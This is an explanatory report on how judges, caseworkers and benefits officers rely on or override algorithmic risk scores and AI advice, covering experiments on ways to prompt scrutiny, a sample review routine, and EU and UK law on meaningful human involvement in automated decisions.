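American judges often see a risk score when they decide whether to release someone before trial. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes a randomised trial of one such score, the Public Safety Assessment, in Dane County, Wisconsin. The assessment rates the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or commit a new crime, and flags a risk of violence. A set of rules combines these ratings with other considerations to produce a recommendation. The judge received the assessment in an effectively random selection of cases, and had a police officer's sworn account of the incident in every case.

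The trial reported in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) covered 1,891 cases and found no clear effect of the assessment on the judge's decisions. The judge agreed with the recommendation in almost 70% of cases, and when the judge disagreed, the recommendation tended to be harsher than the decision. Without the comparison group, the agreement rate could have suggested too much influence, because if the assessment changed little, the judge must have been reaching many of the same decisions without it.

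*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) points out that a single judge handled all the trial's cases, with and without the assessment. This is the trial's main weakness, because another judge might have followed the assessment closely or ignored it entirely.

Virginia was the first state to build risk assessment into its sentencing guidelines so that the lowest-risk drug and property offenders could receive alternative sentences, according to *Judging Risk*. Judges there are free to disregard the scores. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that the scores lengthened sentences for high-scoring defendants and shortened them for low-scoring ones. Over time, judges appeared to use the scores less, and there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell. The version published in 2024 reports that judges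 departed from the recommendations systematically, which suggests that they had aims other than those built into the tool.

A similar decline occurred in Kentucky, which made risk assessment a mandatory part of pretrial release decisions in 2011. Judges released more defendants at first, but the increase had almost disappeared within a few years, according to Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's account of the research. These two states are a reason to doubt that officials always defer more to a tool as they get used to it. Judges might lose interest in a score that often contradicts them, especially if they rarely see evidence that it was right.

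*Ghosting the Machine* (2023) reports interviews with 23 judges and other court officials in Pennsylvania, where judges overwhelmingly ignored a new sentencing tool. They called it "useless", "boring" and "a waste of time". The study attributes this to organisational causes, such as local customs about pre-sentence reports, and argues that distrust of algorithms cannot explain it. A judge who wants to decide quickly can save time by not reading the tool's score.

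Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the research on risk scores in criminal courts and found that the scores have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Judges often override the scores, and there is little evidence on when overriding them improves decisions and when it makes them worse.

The scores are not especially accurate, which gives judges some reason to override them. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six tools for pretrial decisions. When a defendant who went on to miss court or reoffend was compared with one who did not, the tools gave the first the higher score about 64% to 73% of the time, depending on the study, compared with 50% for guessing. Most tools in use rely on older statistical methods and a few facts, such as age and criminal record. Judges' indifference to them is therefore weak evidence of how officials would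 treat a well-written draft from a current language model.

### Child welfare workers

In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) used transcripts of 41 recorded meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, to study how officials talk about a risk score when they see it. Teams of caseworkers discussed 207 reports of possible abuse or neglect and decided which to investigate. For a randomly chosen subset of reports, the team could see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted the child's risk of being removed from home within two years. Teams were instructed to look at the score only after their first discussion.

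The teams spent an average of 12.15 minutes on each report, although some reports took one minute and others 40. They spent about three minutes reviewing the family's history, four and a half reading the new report and just under three discussing it, which left less than two minutes for everything else. The average is close to the ten and a half minutes in the hypothetical benefits office, but here several people shared the work on each report.

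What caseworkers did with the score depended mostly on whether it agreed with them:

- When it agreed, they noted this and moved on. Eiermann and colleagues found no case in which anyone questioned a score that matched the team's view.
- They found scores in the middle of the scale uninformative. One caseworker said of a 12, "That's a very neutral number for me."
- When it disagreed, they usually explained it away. They said, for instance, that it gave too much weight to old problems or could not take account of a recent divorce.

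Eiermann and colleagues found only two decisions that changed because of a high score. In both, the team had planned not to investigate but reconsidered after seeing the score, which was 16 in one case and 20 in the other. A statistical test showed no association between scores and decisions, but it was too imprecise to rule out the odds of an investigation being about three times as high at a score of 20 as at a score of 1. The caseworkers also knew that researchers were recording them, which may have encouraged them to discuss cases more thoroughly.

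The caseworkers often had good reason to keep their own decision. Even a child with the highest score had only a 35% chance of being removed from home within two years, and the score did not include the new report, which the caseworkers had just read. It is more worrying that they never questioned a score that agreed with them, because if the team and the tool make the same mistake, the team will only feel reassured. One caseworker said that if the score supports your decision, "you're good". This is the clearest sign in these studies of people using an algorithm to stop deliberating, although they had already made the decision themselves.

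Larger experiments confirm that scores can somewhat influence decisions. In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) evaluated 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County. When supervisors could see a score, they arranged more foster care and services for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell. Using a score mainly to notice the most serious cases is quite different from approving whatever the system proposes. *Better Together?* (2025) describes another field experiment, with a sample of 4,681, in which workers could choose to consult a score. They did so in at least 73% of decisions, and children's wellbeing improved.

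Experience may affect how closely officials follow an algorithm's score. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that less experienced staff on a child abuse hotline made decisions that matched the scores more closely than did senior colleagues who had done the job before the tool arrived. The newer staff may have deferred to the scores, or the senior staff may have learned to look for different things. The study compares existing staff, so it can't separate these explanations.

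Staff can also notice when a score is wrong. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a technical fault caused a child welfare tool to display some incorrect scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) found that staff overrode the score more often when it was wrong. They could do this without knowing about the fault because they had other information about the family that could make a score look odd. This is good evidence that a human check can work on real cases, though many of the errors were small and staff did not catch them all. Snow also found, in interviews with officials who used algorithmic tools, that deference was rare.

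### Systems that officials almost never override

Some officials accept nearly every recommendation. Polish job centres used a computer profile to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined what help they could get. Staff could change the category but did so in fewer than 1% of cases, according to the Panoptykon Foundation (2015), a Polish digital rights group. Prison staff in Catalonia use RisCanvi, a tool that estimates the risk of reoffending, and the newspaper La Vanguardia reported in 2021 that they departed from it in about 3% of cases. Spanish police use VioGén to estimate the risk that a victim of domestic violence will be attacked again. An audit by the Eticas Foundation (2022) found that officers kept its risk level in about 95% of cases.

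These override rates are far below the 30% in Dane County, but they don't prove that nobody checked. If the Polish system put 99.5% of people in the right category, even the most careful official would have had little to change. The override rate becomes informative only when one also knows how often the system is wrong. If officials override a share o of recommendations and a share q are wrong, then even if every override corrects an error,

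$$\text{overreliance} \ge 1-\frac{o}{q}$$

Staff overrode the Polish system in 1% of cases or fewer. If it put 5% of people in the wrong category, staff must have accepted at least 80% of its errors. If it was wrong for only 1%, they could have corrected every error.

It is hard to say what counts as an error in a risk score. If the tool gives someone a 10% chance of reoffending and he reoffends, the estimate may still have been right. An agency can compare predictions with outcomes across thousands of cases, but an individual official rarely finds out whether her override was a good one.

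Some disagreement never appears in the records. An official who fills in the questionnaire behind a score can change her answers until she gets the result she wants, and the system will then record that she agreed with it. She may also accept a score she thinks is wrong because an override needs a written justification or a supervisor's approval. Both would lower the override rate, although she relied on her own judgment only in the first case.

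### Comparing the settings

The studies differ in how long people had, what else they knew and how easily they could see that the advice might be wrong.

| Setting | Time for the decision | Other information | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch civil servants, teacher's contract | Not reported | Written evaluation beside the score | 4.8% followed the algorithm |
| Dutch police, escape routes | Not reported | Map and knowledge of how offenders flee | More trust in advice that matched their judgment |
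| West Point cadets, aircraft | 7 or 10 seconds before the advice | Picture of the aircraft and a guide | Followed about 8% of wrong advice |
| Dane County judge, release before trial | Not reported | Police officer's sworn account | Departed from over 30% of recommendations |
| Douglas County caseworkers, child welfare | About 12 minutes on average | Family history, new report and colleagues | High scores changed two decisions |

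All these people had their own information that could contradict the algorithm, and most of it was already in front of them. The cadets and caseworkers also formed a view before they saw the advice. A benefits officer who sees the mark "pay" when she opens a file, with the bank statements several clicks away, gets the advice before she has seen the evidence or formed a view. The low rates of deference in these studies may therefore not apply to her.

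*Triage Score* (2026) describes a trial in four Utah counties where judges decided on release without a hearing. Judges used an online system that contained the charges, a police statement and, for some defendants, a risk score. They chose for themselves how to search criminal records. Records of those searches could show whether judges look up less when they have a score. This would test the link between recommendations and the use of evidence more directly than an override rate can.

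Expertise seems to help people resist algorithmic advice, but the comparisons are uneven. The cadets resisted wrong advice better than the public, and senior hotline staff departed from the scores more than newer colleagues. The Dutch civil servants also followed the algorithm less than the public did, but they had just lived through the scandal. In addition, all of them saw a version of the task in which the teacher with the lowest score had the best evaluation, while some members of the public saw a less obvious conflict between score and evaluation.

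Few of these studies measured how long people took to decide, and none tested whether a wish to finish caused them to accept a recommendation. In Douglas County and Pennsylvania, a strong wish to finish could even produce very low rates of deference. The Douglas County teams saw the score after they had reached a decision, and changing that decision meant more discussion, so keeping it was quickest. The Pennsylvania judges could decide fastest by ignoring the tool.

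To test whether speed is a cause, researchers would need to record how long decisions take with and without a recommendation. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) study a large US county where this might be possible, because a technical limit let child protection staff see risk scores in morning sessions but not in afternoon ones. If the county had recorded how long each decision took, it could check whether the scores shortened discussions, and on which cases. It would also need records from before it adopted the tool, since staff may decide faster in the afternoon because they are tired.

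## What makes people scrutinise AI advice more, and what it costs in time

Child welfare teams in Douglas County discussed each case before they looked at the risk score, and other agencies could do the same. They could also allow more time, reward accuracy or hold officials responsible for mistakes. Any of these might keep officials from following some wrong recommendations, but it might also lead them to reject correct ones, and most take time away from other cases. In *Do People Appropriately Rely on AI-Advice?*, Raees, Khan and colleagues (2026) reviewed recent experiments and concluded that engaging with advice helps people rely on it sensibly but has drawbacks. They also warn that researchers have largely neglected realistic decisions.

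### Thinking before accepting

Cognitive forcing is a design that makes a person think before she can accept a recommendation. The idea comes from medicine, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs interrupt a doctor's quick judgment. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions in an online experiment with 199 people:

- Advice second: people could revise their first answer afterwards.
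- Advice on request: people saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.
- Enforced waiting: a message said for 30 seconds that the AI was processing the image, and then the suggestion appeared.

Participants looked at photographs of meals and had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, then replace it with something that tasted similar but had less. The simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient on a quarter of the questions. For comparison, some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and some had no AI. The table shows the share of answers that identified the right ingredient. The figures for questions where the AI was right are calculated from the other two columns, so they are approximate.

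| Design | AI wrong | AI right | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 40% | 42% |
| Advice shown immediately | 8% | 72% | 56% |
| Cognitive forcing | 27% | 67% | 57% |

Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance from 64% to 48%, but overall accuracy hardly changed. When the AI was wrong, people who used forcing were still much less accurate than people who had no AI. Forcing raised accuracy by 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about five when the AI was right. On these figures, it would raise overall accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than about 21% of the time. The five-point loss could partly be chance, and an agency might accept it if following a wrong recommendation does more harm than rejecting a right one.

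Buçinca and colleagues also measured need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys demanding thought. They conclude that people who scored high on it benefited more from forcing. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of answers that got both the ingredient and its replacement right from 2% to 11% among high scorers, but only from 3% to 6% among low scorers. Both groups improved about equally at spotting the ingredient, so low scorers may still catch simpler mistakes.

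Participants rated the forcing designs 2.95 out of 5 for complexity, compared with 2.64 for immediate advice. Buçinca and colleagues also report that people who did better when the AI was wrong trusted and liked the system less. They describe this as a trade-off between effective designs and popular ones. However, average trust and liking did not differ significantly between forcing and immediate advice. People who catch an AI making mistakes may simply think less of it, which would not be a fault in the design.

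The three versions would take different amounts of a benefits officer's time. A 30-second wait on each of 40 files adds 20 minutes a day, or less if she reads the file while she waits. Advice on request needs only a click. Showing the advice after she has decided takes the most time. In the drift diffusion example, seeing a mark that was right 85% of the time saved a careful officer 1.4 minutes a file, so hiding every mark until she had decided would add about 56 minutes a day, plus the time to look again at files where she and the system disagreed. The experiment found no significant differences between the three versions, but it was too small to rank them reliably.

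Enforced waiting is especially attractive if the officer accepts AI recommendations because she prefers fast decisions, since accepting one no longer closes the file any sooner. In an office, though, she could work on another file while she waits.

### More time when the AI is unsure

*Deciding Fast and Slow*, which treats overreliance on AI as a form of anchoring, tested whether extra time helps people move away from an AI's answer. In its first experiment, 47 people predicted whether students would pass a course. They saw the AI's prediction from the start and had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each student. They could not move on early, so answering quickly did not save them any time. The researchers reversed a correct AI prediction in eight of the 36 cases.

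People rejected 48% of the reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. On the other 28 cases, they disagreed with the AI only about 10% of the time, however long they had, even though seven of those predictions were also wrong. The extra time apparently helped people catch mistakes they already knew enough to recognise, but it made each decision two and a half times as long.

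The second experiment, with 479 people, tested whether the benefit was possible without extra time. Everyone with AI help had an average of 17.5 seconds per case, but the researchers divided the time differently.

| How researchers divided the time | Accuracy when the AI was unsure and wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Equally | 36.4% | 61.5% |
| 10 or 25 seconds at random | 36.2% | 61.1% |
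| 25 seconds when the AI was unsure, 10 when it was confident | 37.5% | 61.0% |
| The same, and people knew whether the AI was confident | 43.8% | 61.9% |

Giving people more of their time for the cases where the AI was uncertain barely helped unless they knew the reason. *Deciding Fast and Slow* had no group that knew the AI's confidence but had equal time for every case, so knowing the confidence may alone have produced the gain. People who got the extra time without being told why also agreed less often with the AI's confident predictions, 84% of the time compared with 88% under equal time. They may have concluded that the AI was worse than it was.

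None of this raised overall accuracy. People working alone, with 25 seconds per case, got 61.9% right, the same as the best group with AI help. The AI's confidence was also a weak guide to its mistakes, because it was wrong on 50% of the cases where it was unsure and 30% of those where it was confident. An agency would gain more from the same policy if its system made most of its errors on cases it marked as uncertain.

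### Slowing down by itself

There is little evidence that a compulsory pause alone makes people think better, although it is easy to enforce. In one online comparison of techniques, 3,667 people answered problems that tend to prompt a quick wrong answer, with no AI involved. Making them wait 10 or 20 seconds before answering did not improve their scores. Requiring them to justify each answer in a sentence or more helped slightly, as did paying them for right answers.

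Debiasing training, which teaches people to recognise common errors of reasoning, worked best. Participants tried three questions that illustrate such errors, saw the right answers and were told to reflect. A longer version added explanations and asked them to write down what they had learned. Participants were tested immediately after the training, so an agency cannot assume one session will still affect decisions months later.

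Another experiment, with nearly 1,500 people, compared instructions to answer fast, to reflect deeply or simply to give the best answer. People got 52.2% of statistical reasoning problems right when told to answer fast, 61.6% when told to reflect and 58.9% when told only to give the best answer. Hurrying clearly reduced accuracy, but reflecting raised it by only 2.7 percentage points, a gain that was statistically significant in just one version of the analysis.

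An office that already hurries its staff should therefore remove that pressure before advising them to reflect. More time also cannot give people knowledge they lack. An officer who does not know that an allowance is exempt from the income limit will not learn it by looking at the payslip for another minute. The 30-second wait in the meal experiment may have been more useful than an ordinary pause because it came before the advice, when people could still form their own answer.

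Writing a reason takes longer than pausing. If a one-sentence reason takes a minute to write, the officer would spend 40 minutes a day on them. But an office that already requires a report for every override could shorten that report and ask for a sentence on every decision. Officers could then no longer avoid writing by agreeing with the system.

### Rewards and feedback

In Shaw and Nave's third study, 450 participants answered the same kind of problems as before, with a chatbot that was sometimes set to give wrong answers. About half earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. The others got no bonus or feedback.

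| When people consulted the chatbot | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Overrode its wrong answers | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Followed its right answers | 87.6% | 92.2% |

Unlike cognitive forcing in the meal experiment, combining money with feedback improved how people used both right and wrong advice, though they still followed 57.7% of the wrong answers. Because the two changes were made together, it is unclear whether the money or the feedback mattered more.

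Much of the improvement in Shaw and Nave's study probably came from people thinking harder in general. On the one problem each person had to answer without the chatbot, accuracy rose from 42.4% to 64.2%. When a faulty chatbot was available, accuracy rose from 30.7% to 45.5%. The gap between working alone and having a faulty chatbot thus grew from about 12 percentage points to 19, because people who could do considerably better still let wrong answers mislead them.

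A benefits officer can read feedback in seconds, but producing it takes longer. The office has no list of correct decisions to check against, so someone has to examine the file again. A bonus for accuracy would require the same work.

### Accountability for accuracy and for speed

People who expect to defend a decision have a reason to check it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in 2000 that students made fewer automation errors when they had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but only when the researchers did not hold them accountable.

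Accountability had a less clear effect on professionals. When Mosier, Skitka and colleagues imposed it on professional pilots in simulated flights, the pilots' performance did not change significantly. Feeling accountable may matter more than being told you are. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (1996) found that students and commercial pilots who felt accountable verified the automation more. But this is a correlation, and careful people may feel more accountable because they are careful. Pilots also answer for their flying every working day, so an experimenter could probably add little to their sense of accountability. The same may be true of officials who already sign their decisions.

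In the checking model, the officer who felt only a tenth of the harm from a missed error checked each file for two minutes. If accountability for accuracy doubled the harm she felt, she would check each file for six minutes. Each day she would miss fewer than two errors instead of four, but she would spend over two and a half hours more on checks.

Accountability for speed works against accountability for mistakes. If a target for closed files made each minute of checking feel like 2.2 minutes, the officer would return to two-minute checks, and the agency would gain nothing from holding her accountable for her mistakes. Managers who want both speed and accuracy therefore have to decide how many files a careful officer can close and set the target at that number.

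### Explanations

Explanations are meant to help people see when an AI is wrong, which requires people to read them critically. Buçinca and colleagues argue that people instead tend to treat explanations as a general sign that the AI is competent. All the AI designs in their experiment included explanations, but when participants saw the advice immediately, they found the right ingredient on only 8% of the questions where the AI was wrong. No group saw advice without an explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether the explanations helped a little or made things worse.

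Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, studied why explanations of AI advice can backfire. They asked 200 people to judge whether 12 used cars were worth more or less than $15,000, before and after seeing an AI's answer. About half also saw how much features of the car had contributed to that answer. The AI was 98% accurate in testing, so the researchers altered some of its inputs to produce mistakes. On average, each participant changed one right answer to match wrong advice and 0.6 wrong answers to match right advice.

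Explanations made the AI seem more transparent, which was directly linked to resisting wrong advice. But people who found the AI transparent also thought it more competent and gave it more of the responsibility for the decision, and both were linked to accepting more wrong advice. These indirect links outweighed the direct one.

This account is plausible, but the experiment supports it only weakly. People who saw explanations did not clearly accept more wrong advice than people who saw none. Matschak and colleagues also measured trust and responsibility in a survey after the task, so some participants may have decided that the AI was competent because they had just followed it.

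Explanations work better when they help people find mistakes faster. The clearest case is the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, where a wrong route drawn on the maze visibly crossed a wall. For a benefits officer, the equivalent might be a link from the mark to the payslip line it is based on. A chart showing "income: high importance" would leave her to search for the payslip herself.

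Links could save a lot of time. Suppose the officer has 40 files a day containing six wrong marks, and each error she finds takes ten minutes to correct. A seven-hour day then leaves her about 9.2 minutes to check each file. In the checking model, she would miss about one error a day. If links halved the time needed to find an error, she could catch just as many in 4.6 minutes per file and save three hours a day. As with the barring referral summaries, though, links would not reveal an omission.

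### A routine for the benefits officer

Applying every measure to every file would take the whole day, but the officer could use each one where it is most useful. In the routine below, she checks most files briefly and spends longer on ten that the system marks as uncertain or where a mistake would do the most harm. The screen shows why a file needs more time. On four randomly chosen files, the mark stays hidden until she has noted her own answer.

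Officers also audit one another's work. Each day, every officer decides three of a colleague's files again without seeing the mark or the original decision. The colleague accepted the mark on two of these files and overrode it on the third. Each officer also receives one planted error, which is an old file with a deliberately wrong mark. The file is already closed, so no claimant's money depends on it.

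The minutes are assumptions for the invented office, and a real agency would have to measure its own.

| Part of the routine | Time | Hours a day | Closest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 ordinary files | 5.2 minutes each | 2.6 | None needed: this is her normal work |
| 10 uncertain or high-stakes files | 14.2 minutes each | 2.4 | Extra time with a stated reason, in predictions about students |
| Correcting errors | 10 minutes each, about five a day | 0.8 | None needed |
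| Own judgment first on 4 files | 5 extra minutes each | 0.3 | Advice second, in the meal and alien experiments |
| Audits of 2 acceptances and 1 override | 12 minutes each | 0.6 | Indirect: bonus and feedback on reasoning problems |
| 1 planted error, and feedback on all of this | 15 minutes | 0.3 | Reversed predictions, used to measure reliance |
| Total | | 7.0 | |

The tests in the last column used short, low-stakes tasks, and their participants were not benefits officers. The tests support separate parts of the routine, which could work better or worse when combined.

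Hidden marks, audits and planted errors take 71 minutes a day. The routine makes up for this by moving checking time to the files where errors are most likely. If four of the six wrong marks are among the ten files that get longer checks, the officer would miss about one error a day, the same as if she spent 9.2 minutes on every file and did no audits.

This depends heavily on the system's ability to signal when it might be wrong. If its errors were spread evenly over all 40 files, the same routine would miss about 1.7 errors a day. With a confidence signal as weak as the one in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, even the best division of her time would free only about five minutes, far too little to cover the rest. An agency should therefore check a few hundred old files to see where the system's errors fall before it shortens any checks. Picking files where a mistake would be harmful is still sensible,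 but it does not by itself make errors easier to find.

These comparisons assume an officer spends all her available time checking. The officer in the invented example accepted four wrong marks, as many as she would if she checked for only two minutes. If audits and planted errors got her to use the checking times in the table, she would catch about three more errors a day before they reached a claimant.

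Auditing acceptances as well as overrides matters because most undetected mistakes are in the acceptances. In the example, an audit of all four overrides would find the two right marks she wrongly rejected, but none of the four wrong marks she accepted. Auditing only overrides would also give her another reason to avoid disagreeing. Auditing two acceptances a day per officer gives 40 per officer in a month of 20 working days. If 11% of accepted marks are wrong, the margin of error for one officer is about ten percentage points either way, which is too wide to judge her fairly. For an office with ten officers it is about three points, which is narrow enough for managers to see whether wrong marks are getting through.

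Planted errors reveal overreliance sooner, because the office already knows these marks are wrong. An officer who accepts 67% of wrong marks would accept about 13 of the 20 planted in a month. She would also learn of each mistake she made the same day, much as Shaw and Nave's participants did. The planted errors should resemble the system's real ones, or she will learn to tell them apart.

Too many planted errors could make officers distrust a good system, so *Deciding Fast and Slow* limited its reversed predictions to eight. If a system were wrong on only 1% of files, one planted error a day would more than triple the errors an officer saw. This might keep her alert, since people tend to miss rare targets, but it might also lead her to reject more correct marks. Telling officers the system's error rate, excluding planted errors, should reduce that risk.

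Officers also need to see that their reviews achieve something. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed conversations between students and an AI learning assistant. Each tutor had to comment on at least five conversations a week. The tutors disliked the repetition and could not see whether their comments had any effect. A filter that let them choose which conversations to review made the work more interesting, and they liked sharing examples, but they remained unsure whether their comments mattered. Faas and colleagues conclude that a better interface cannot resolve this doubt unless reviewers' comments visibly change the system.

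In a benefits office, someone would therefore have to tell officers which audited errors led to a corrected payment or a change in the system. Letting officers choose their audit files, as the tutors did, would make the work less dull, but the sample would no longer be random.

An agency could test the whole routine by introducing it in a randomly chosen half of its teams and having the same auditors re-decide 400 accepted marks from each half. This sample would be large enough to detect a fall in wrong acceptances from 11% to 5%. At 12 minutes a file, the audit would take 160 hours, or about 23 working days for one person.

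## What the law asks of a human reviewer

An agency could choose to adopt such a routine, but few laws would require it to. Laws on AI in government usually require a person to be involved but don't specify how long she must spend or how many mistakes she must catch. An officer who accepts an AI recommendation after ten seconds would comply with some of these laws and break others.

### The AI Act and automation bias

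Article 14 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 covers human oversight of high-risk systems, which include those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely on it automatically, which the Act calls "automation bias".

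Article 26 separately requires the deployer, here the benefits office, to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

An officer who has taken a course on automation bias and has a working override button could still accept every mark in ten seconds. The provider would probably still have complied with Article 14, because it covers what the system allows people to do, not what they do. The office is at greater legal risk, since a claimant could argue that an officer with 40 files a day lacks the necessary support, but the Act does not define support by minutes or number of files. Knowing that a system can be wrong is also weak protection. Skitka's students knew this about their flight aid and still followed most of its wrong instructions.

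Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, such as by matching faces on camera. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, although the law can exempt police, border and asylum authorities where this would be disproportionate. If each person accepted 67% of wrong matches and they judged independently, both would accept 45% of them. If the second person could see the first one's approval, the figure could be much closer to 67%.

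These duties do not yet bind a benefits office. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments that entered into force on 27 July postponed them. The new date for high-risk uses such as benefits is 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a page by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The amending text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), leaves Articles 14 and 26 unchanged but softens a general duty to train staff. Organisations must now support their staff's understanding of AI, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

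These rules may not apply to systems that summarize files. The Act can exempt a system that only does preparatory work for a decision, provided it does not profile people. A provider could argue that summarizing a file is preparatory work, even though what the summary leaves out can affect the decision.

### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. It allows exceptions for explicit consent, for contracts that require such a decision, and for laws that authorise it with suitable safeguards. A public authority would normally have to rely on the last exception.

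An agency cannot avoid Article 22, which covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, just by adding a human signature, according to guidance that European data protection regulators adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018. Oversight must be more than a token gesture, and the person responsible must have the authority and competence to change the decision. Routinely applying automated profiles without influencing the result does not count as oversight.

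The SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 (C-634/21) went further. It concerned a German credit agency that gives lenders a score predicting whether a person will repay. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA answered only in general terms and argued that the lenders made the decisions, not SCHUFA.

The EU's Court of Justice disagreed, holding that producing a score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter, carry out or end a contract. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score, and relied on the German court's finding that a poor score led to refusal in almost every case. It also reasoned that if only the lender's refusal counted, the applicant would have trouble getting an explanation, because the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

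By the same reasoning, a central fraud unit that sends risk scores to local benefits offices might be making automated decisions, even though a local officer signs every letter. This is plausible but not certain, because the SCHUFA judgment concerned a private company and contracts. The Court also did not specify how to measure whether an office draws strongly on a score, or what percentage would be enough. In the invented office, a claimant's lawyer could point out that the officer followed 36 of 40 marks. The agency could reply that she had reached the same answer by herself on 31 files and followed only five of the nine marks she disagreed with.

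Regulators do enforce Article 22. The Dutch data protection authority has fined Uber €824,990,000, partly for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts when it suspected fraud or customers rated them poorly. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* traces the case to complaints from 171 French drivers. Gore-Langton (2026) reports in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights* that the fine is the second-largest ever under European privacy law. Uber has appealed.

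The authority found that those decisions were fully automated, so the fine is of little help in judging how the law treats hurried reviewers. A 2023 judgment of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal is more relevant. Uber had argued that its staff reviewed some account deactivations, but the court found this review to be little more than symbolic. Signing off on a recommendation in ten seconds is therefore risky under EU law, especially if the office's records show that reviewers never change the outcome.

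### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, and its version still carries the EU title, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), but Articles 22A to 22D have since replaced Article 22. Under the new articles, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling.

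The new rules allow most solely automated decisions, but when the effects are significant, the organisation must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) dates these duties from 5 February 2026 and notes that they do not cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, even if AI materially influenced the result.

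An office that passes off hurried signatures as meaningful review can therefore avoid the safeguards and save time. The claimant may not know enough about how the office works to object. She keeps any ordinary right of appeal, and LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on human review in public services, points out that other review and transparency duties often apply.

The regulator has tried to define a real review. ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) lists what the person should do or have:

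- assess the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome
- be able to influence that outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
- understand the system's logic, output, limits and risks
- take account of the data and factors behind the decision

The reviewer should apply these criteria to every decision before it takes effect, and the organisation should record how she was involved. Designing the system or entering the data does not count as involvement.

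An officer who signs off a recommendation in ten seconds without looking at the claimant's data would not meet the ICO's criteria. The criteria are less clear about an officer who reads all the data the system used but nothing else. If a payslip explains an odd income figure but the system never processed it, the payslip is not among the factors behind the recommendation. The ICO could still expect the officer to open the payslip, because its list of criteria is not exhaustive, but an office that treats the list as a form to fill in might not.

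The guidance is also still a draft. The ICO updated it in March and put it out for consultation, and ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, describes its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. Practice also seems to vary between organisations. ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that they implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

The ICO does not accept spot checks as sufficient human involvement, because no human is involved in the decisions that go unchecked. An office might have strong evidence that its system is almost never wrong on simple claims, and so let officers sign those unread. That may be the best use of their time, but legally these are solely automated decisions. The office may still make them if it provides the required safeguards. If the system uses health data, as it might for disability benefits, the decision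 generally also needs either the claimant's explicit consent or both a basis in law and a substantial public interest.

Reviewing decisions on request can take less time than signing all of them. If two of the day's 40 claimants asked for a human review, the officer could spend an hour on each and have five hours left for difficult files. But few claimants would report a wrong "pay" mark, because the error favors them. Some people who should ask for a review will also be too ill, or too confused by the letter, to do so.

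*Automated individual decision-making* (2018) sets out parallel rules for police and other law enforcement bodies, with the same definition of a solely automated decision. These rules cover only decisions adverse to the person, whereas the ICO's guidance on benefits treats both approving and refusing a claim as significant decisions.

### The duty to inquire

Even when human involvement is meaningful, English public law separately requires a public authority to take reasonable steps to get the information it needs for a decision. The duty is named after Tameside, a council near Manchester whose newly elected members decided to keep its grammar schools instead of carrying out an approved plan for comprehensive schools. The Secretary of State doubted that the council could select pupils in time, since teachers were threatening not to cooperate, and ordered it to follow the approved plan.

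The case reached the House of Lords in 1976. According to Huq's account, Lord Diplock asked whether the minister had considered the right question, which was whether the difficulties made it unreasonable for the council to proceed, and whether he had taken reasonable steps to answer it. The minister had not established whether the council could run a reasonably satisfactory selection without the teachers, so he had not informed himself adequately.

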